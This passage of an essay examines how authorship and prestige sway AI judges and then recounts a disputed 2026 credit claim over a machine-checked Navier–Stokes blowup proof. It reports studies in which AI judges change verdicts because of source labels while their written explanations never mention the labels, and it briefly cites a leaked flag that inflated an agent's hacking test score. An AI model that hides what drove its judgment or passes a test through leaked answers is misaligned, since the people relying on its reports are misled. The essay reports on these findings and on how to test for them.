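Prestige is harder to dismiss because a reviewer cannot repeat a two-year experiment, and a famous laboratory may have better equipment and more to lose from fraud. But prestige partly reflects past credit instead of past accuracy. Scientists who are already well known get more than their share of recognition, which Merton called the Matthew effect. Reviewers who favour a university because of its reputation also add to that reputation. Prestige should have no weight in deciding whether a conclusion follows from the data. For the parts a reviewer can't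 check, it would be better to know how often other scientists have reproduced the laboratory's results.

Even if prestige predicted quality, a researcher at a little-known university who wrote a good paper could still reasonably object to losing marks because of other people's weak papers. Like the claims reason, this objection concerns what the judge owes someone, but here it counts against considering origin.

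### Hiding the author or asking about the effect

One remedy is to hide the author's name, since an AI judge can't respond to a name it never receives. *Prestige over merit* (2025) describes the version that journals use, double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers do not know each other's identities. In Haverals and Martin's experiment, models that saw no labels chose GPT-4's passages 49.4% of the time, close to an even split.

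However, a text can reveal something about its author even without a name. Popov had the three companies' models write 90 texts and then score them with no author in the filename. GPT scored texts by its own company's model 0.34 points higher than expected, and Gemini 0.55 higher, while Claude scored its own 0.28 lower. *LLM-REVal* (2025) found that AI reviewers preferred AI-written papers and suggests that stylistic features, such as a more varied vocabulary, may explain this preference. The judges may like that style without recognizing the author, but deleting the name would not help either way.

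An evaluation that removes authors' names also has to remove them from every text. *The Silent Judge* (2025) found that models preferred answers labelled as human to those labelled as AI, and preferred both to answers labelled as coming from an "unknown" source. A judge that saw names on some texts and "unknown" on others could therefore penalize the anonymous ones.

There is weaker evidence for the other remedy, asking the model how the source affected its rating. In *The Silent Judge*, labels changed the models' verdicts, but none of their written justifications mentioned a label. Haverals and Martin compared 5,846 pairs of explanations in which the same model judged the same two passages with the labels swapped. The model changed its choice in 32.5% of the pairs. When both explanations discussed whether the passages followed the rules of the style, the model used that argument to favor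 a different passage 30% of the time.

These models had to justify a choice but were never asked about the label, so a direct question might reveal more about its influence. DeepSeek did mention the author's nationality when it rejected the statement on Taiwan, and the researchers learned from this what to look for. But Sonnet's remark about the suspicious interval shows that a model can notice a problem without correcting for it. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) therefore measures separately whether a label changes a verdict and whether the explanation mentions the label.

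Testing an AI judge for the effect is more reliable than asking it about the effect. The University of Zurich suggests running each question with and without the source and comparing the answers. Scores vary between identical runs, so both versions need several runs. An average over many documents can also miss the effect, since Popov found that the same name could help one document and hurt another. A press release on idw, a German science news service, also recommends scoring a text separately on its evidence, logic, clarity and treatment of counter-arguments. This may help, but the arguments that switched sides when the labels changed suggest that fixed criteria alone won't remove the bias.

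Hiding the author is the better default when the judge can assess the text itself. If some claims need a source's track record, the judge can score the text before seeing the record and again afterwards, to show how much the record changed the result. The judge can still be told how the work was done. Editors reviewing the Chinese transplant papers, for example, needed to know where the organs came from and whether the donors had consented, but not the surgeons' names.

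## A machine-checked proof whose credit is disputed

A reader can check a mathematical proof without knowing who wrote it, because every step is on the page, and software can now check the steps. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Mathematicians were already arguing about where the solution had come from. The theorem is true whoever wins that argument, but credit, prizes and researchers' trust in AI companies depend partly on the outcome.

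The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can, according to the equations, reach infinite speed in a finite time, which they call blowup. Real fluids can't do this, so a blowup marks a point where the equations stop describing them. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a proof of any one of four statements, each of which would settle the problem. Under statements A and B, a fluid with no outside force on it always stays smooth, while under C and D the motion can break down when a smooth outside force is allowed.

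Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, mathematicians in Madrid, developed an unusual way to prove blowup. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that they combine an infinite sequence of well-behaved solutions, which they call layers, into one that blows up. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. But the outside force they needed was too rough to meet the institute's conditions.

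### The two accounts

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic spent about a year trying to make the force smooth. They worked privately, not for their employers, and used several AI models, including Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. On 15 August they obtained a blowup for the Euler equations under a smooth force, and a week later they had a computer-checked proof. They wanted to spend several more weeks making the AI-written argument readable, but they published on 7 September because word of their progress had reached OpenAI. Buckmaster apologized that one of the papers was "AI slop". The mathematician Terence Tao, who had heard some of the key ideas from Buckmaster by phone, still called the work a remarkable achievement (Tao 2026).

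*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) gives OpenAI's account. On 1 September, its staff heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the institute's prize problems, and set a new internal model to work on all the open ones. Separate groups of agents tried the different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to find a blowup for the Euler equations with no outside force. The staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler result, and used Codex to pass useful ideas between groups. On 5 September, 88 hours after the start, a group of about 10,000 agents found a Navier–Stokes blowup under a smooth force. OpenAI says it realized only later that the rumours were about Buckmaster and Alpöge, and then offered them a joint announcement.

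Buckmaster spoke to OpenAI twice on 6 September. He says the word "forced" alarmed him because he knew of almost nobody else using that approach, and that OpenAI eventually agreed it had sent its first prompt after hearing about his work. He says he asked whether the model had trained on the drafts he had put into Codex, and OpenAI didn't answer. According to Buckmaster, OpenAI proposed that he alone write a paper presenting its result, and Sébastien Bubeck, who leads its mathematics research, twice said he wanted Alpöge removed as an author. When Buckmaster said he would go public, the reply was "Why would you ruin your career?", which Live Science used as the title of its article.

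Bubeck calls the allegations false and inflammatory. He says one option they discussed was for Buckmaster to lead a rewrite of OpenAI's own proof, and that he thought it would be inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to be an author of the rewrite.

OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before the pair published it. At first it also said that "de-identified data" from their use of its products was unlikely to have improved its models, but that it could not rule this out. A day later, it said that Buckmaster's Codex prompts "over the last two months" could not possibly have influenced the system, including through training, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*. Those two months include the August breakthrough, but Buckmaster says he and Alpöge had put drafts into Codex throughout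 the project, so the stronger denial may not cover the earliest ones.

Comparing the proofs does not settle the matter either. OpenAI says they differ significantly, but eChai Ventures' *The Navier-Stokes Week* (2026), which collects the parties' posts, records Bubeck granting that the Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to Alpöge and Buckmaster's. After starting to read the proof, Alpöge thought it looked more like another, unpublished Euler proof of theirs. The similarity could have an innocent explanation, since Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's approach was already public, OpenAI's agents could read a saved copy of the internet, and the official problem allows an outside force. But even quite different proofs can develop from the same borrowed idea.

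Buckmaster also pointed out that OpenAI began training the model on 28 August, and took this as an admission that it had used data from after his result. But that date does not show when OpenAI collected the data. In his first statement, he had written that he did not know whether OpenAI had used his work and that he was not accusing anyone.

### What the proof checker guarantees

Both sides checked their proofs with Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical definitions, theorems and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows, by fixed rules, from the definitions, the basic axioms or something already proved, and rejects the proof if any step fails. The result doesn't depend on whether a person or an AI wrote the proof, or whether it was stolen, which is about as close as a real check comes to making the source of a claim irrelevant. OpenAI put its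 Lean files online, and The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out that anyone can run the check without taking the company's word for the mathematics.

A mathematician still has to read the final formal statement and the definitions behind it, such as what counts as a smooth force or a solution, to confirm that they mean what mathematicians intended. If the statement left out the condition that the outside force must be smooth, someone could apply an infinite force, and the fluid would reach infinite speed for a trivial reason. Lean would accept the proof because its steps would be correct, even though it proved the wrong theorem. Reading the statement and definitions is much less work than checking every step of a proof that, according to Buckmaster, runs to about 100 pages.

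In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof of blowup for Navier–Stokes with no outside force, and with Matei Coiculescu they released one for the Euler equations. Both proofs have Lean versions. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) describes the strategy for Navier–Stokes. Buckmaster and Alpöge used a computer to build an approximate solution that repeats its own shape at different scales, then proved that an exact solution lies close to it.

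A force of zero counts as smooth, so a blowup from suitable starting conditions with no force also establishes statement C. Someone who distrusted everything OpenAI published could therefore reach the same conclusion from the work of the people who had questioned its conduct.

A checked proof can still leave mathematicians with little idea of why a theorem is true. Tao thinks the November paper on Navier–Stokes needs more work before it is a proper, professionally written proof. Alpöge has also used an internal AI model to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in number theory. That enormous proof exists only in Lean, and mathematicians are still trying to work out its strategy.

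### What the origin still decides

Priority depends on who proved exactly what, and when. OpenAI concedes that Buckmaster and Alpöge were first to prove blowup for Euler with a smooth force, but it claims priority for Navier–Stokes with a smooth force. It had announced a blowup for Euler without a force two months before their November paper. The dates can support these claims even if nobody learns how OpenAI's agents got their ideas.

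Credit is hard to assign from dates alone. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, told Quanta that the heroes of the story are Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. OpenAI's announcement on X named neither of them, and the company's paper lists "OPENAI" as the only author. The Belgian Mathematical Society's *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), an essay by an anonymous researcher, objects that this author listing makes it impossible to tell where the strategy came from or what the company's staff and its agents each contributed. Other mathematicians had complained in August about how OpenAI presented ten earlier results. One of them, Stephen Miller, said that a result on packing spheres relied on his 2016 paper. OpenAI promised updates in line with academic practice.

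The claims reason applies here too, but naming two mathematicians in an announcement would satisfy it for free, unlike the claims behind Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books.

The origin also affects what the proof is evidence of. OpenAI says it released the result to report on the progress of its models. If the model had learned the key idea from Buckmaster's drafts, the theorem would be just as true, but it would be weaker evidence of what the model can discover, much as a leaked flag in the Hugging Face case was no evidence of an agent's skill at hacking. Even on OpenAI's account, the agents could read earlier papers, and staff repeatedly redirected them. The 88 hours therefore measure a company's effort with a very capable model, not what that model would do if left alone with the problem.

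No one will receive the prize soon. TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem* explains that a solution must appear in an approved academic outlet, withstand at least two years of scrutiny and win broad acceptance before the Clay Mathematics Institute will consider awarding it. OpenAI does not intend to claim the money, but the institute may still have to decide whether the people whose ideas led to the solution deserve the prize.

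The most lasting damage may be to openness. Live Science quotes Tao as warning that even a rumour of someone working on a big problem can now set off a massive AI effort to finish it first, and that researchers may stop sharing promising ideas. This worry does not depend on Buckmaster's suspicions, since OpenAI itself says a rumour prompted its effort.

Whether researchers can trust a company's tools with unpublished work is a separate question. Joseph Perla, who runs a software company, told Axios that AI labs read users' chats and copy their ideas every day, but Smithsonian's report of the remark includes no evidence for it. The economist Kevin Bryan accepts that OpenAI followed up rumours about a promising strategy, but says it is unfair to insinuate that the company trained on the pair's prompts. A mathematician deciding whether to paste a year's work into Codex cannot tell which of them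 is right.

Mathematicians had begun setting standards before the dispute. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), endorsed by the International Mathematical Union, appeared in June. Its recommendations to researchers include disclosing the tools they use, attributing ideas properly and taking responsibility for correctness, according to Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence* (2026). Two days after OpenAI's announcement, the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) called the solution a milestone but raised questions about authorship, credit and access to research tools.

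Other objections would apply even if nobody had borrowed anything. Howlett (2026), in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*, reports on a declaration by 25 Fields Medal winners, including Tao. They argue that solving problems matters mainly because it leads people to understanding, and that mass-produced AI proofs endanger that understanding. Timothy Gowers, another winner, refused to sign. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026), he agrees that mathematics faces a crisis, but says that he and many other mathematicians care more about solving problems than the letter suggests. He also discloses that OpenAI gives him free, early access to models but has never paid him, so readers can take his connections into account without dismissing his argument.

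### Records that could settle the dispute

Dated drafts and Lean files can show what Buckmaster and Alpöge had proved by August, but not what OpenAI knew. A researcher who wants to be able to prove a draft's date without revealing the idea in it can publish a hash, a short string of characters that a program computes from the draft. When the draft comes out, anyone can recompute the string and confirm that the draft existed when the hash was published.

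OpenAI holds most of the records that would show where the idea came from. Staff messages from early September could show whether the rumour included the method or only the name of the problem. The prompts and the 2.7 million messages the agents exchanged on Navier–Stokes could show when the idea of a smooth force first appeared and which papers the agents had opened. OpenAI says it offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge all of its prompts. Access logs could show whether anyone opened Buckmaster's Codex sessions, and training records could show whether his drafts were in the data. De-identifying users' data protects their privacy but makes this last point harder to check, because it removes the names that could connect an idea with its author.

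Data-use terms can show what OpenAI had permission to do with Buckmaster's drafts, but not what it did. Live Science notes that it is unclear whether he used Codex as an individual or under a business agreement, which may determine whether OpenAI was allowed to train on them. If training was allowed, OpenAI could have broken no rule and still owe him credit.

OpenAI could also run an experiment by giving the problem to a model that had never trained on data from Codex users. If that model found a similar proof, the drafts were not necessary, though they might still have helped the original model. If it failed, that might only be because it was a weaker model.

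Buckmaster has called for an independent investigation. OpenAI let outside researchers examine the Hugging Face incident, so it could presumably arrange something similar here. Without an investigation, outsiders have to rely on the company's description of its own records.

### Whether an AI system should name its sources

An agent that uses published papers should say which ones its argument depends on, as a human author would. Readers need this information to give credit and to understand the proof. Software can log every document the agent opens, so nobody has to rely on the agent's memory.

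Ideas from training are harder to trace, because a model usually cannot identify their source. AI judges often fail to mention the author labels that changed their verdicts, so a model's claim that an idea is its own is weak evidence. Human mathematicians also forget where they first heard things, but an AI developer can keep a record of the training data and search it for earlier versions of an important idea before announcing a result.

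If the source turns out to be another user's private draft, naming it could do further harm by revealing unpublished work to a possible rival, but keeping quiet would let the rival publish the idea as their own. Developers can mostly avoid this by training on unpublished research only when its author has clearly agreed. If they find such a draft only after training, they should contact its author privately before anyone publishes the result.
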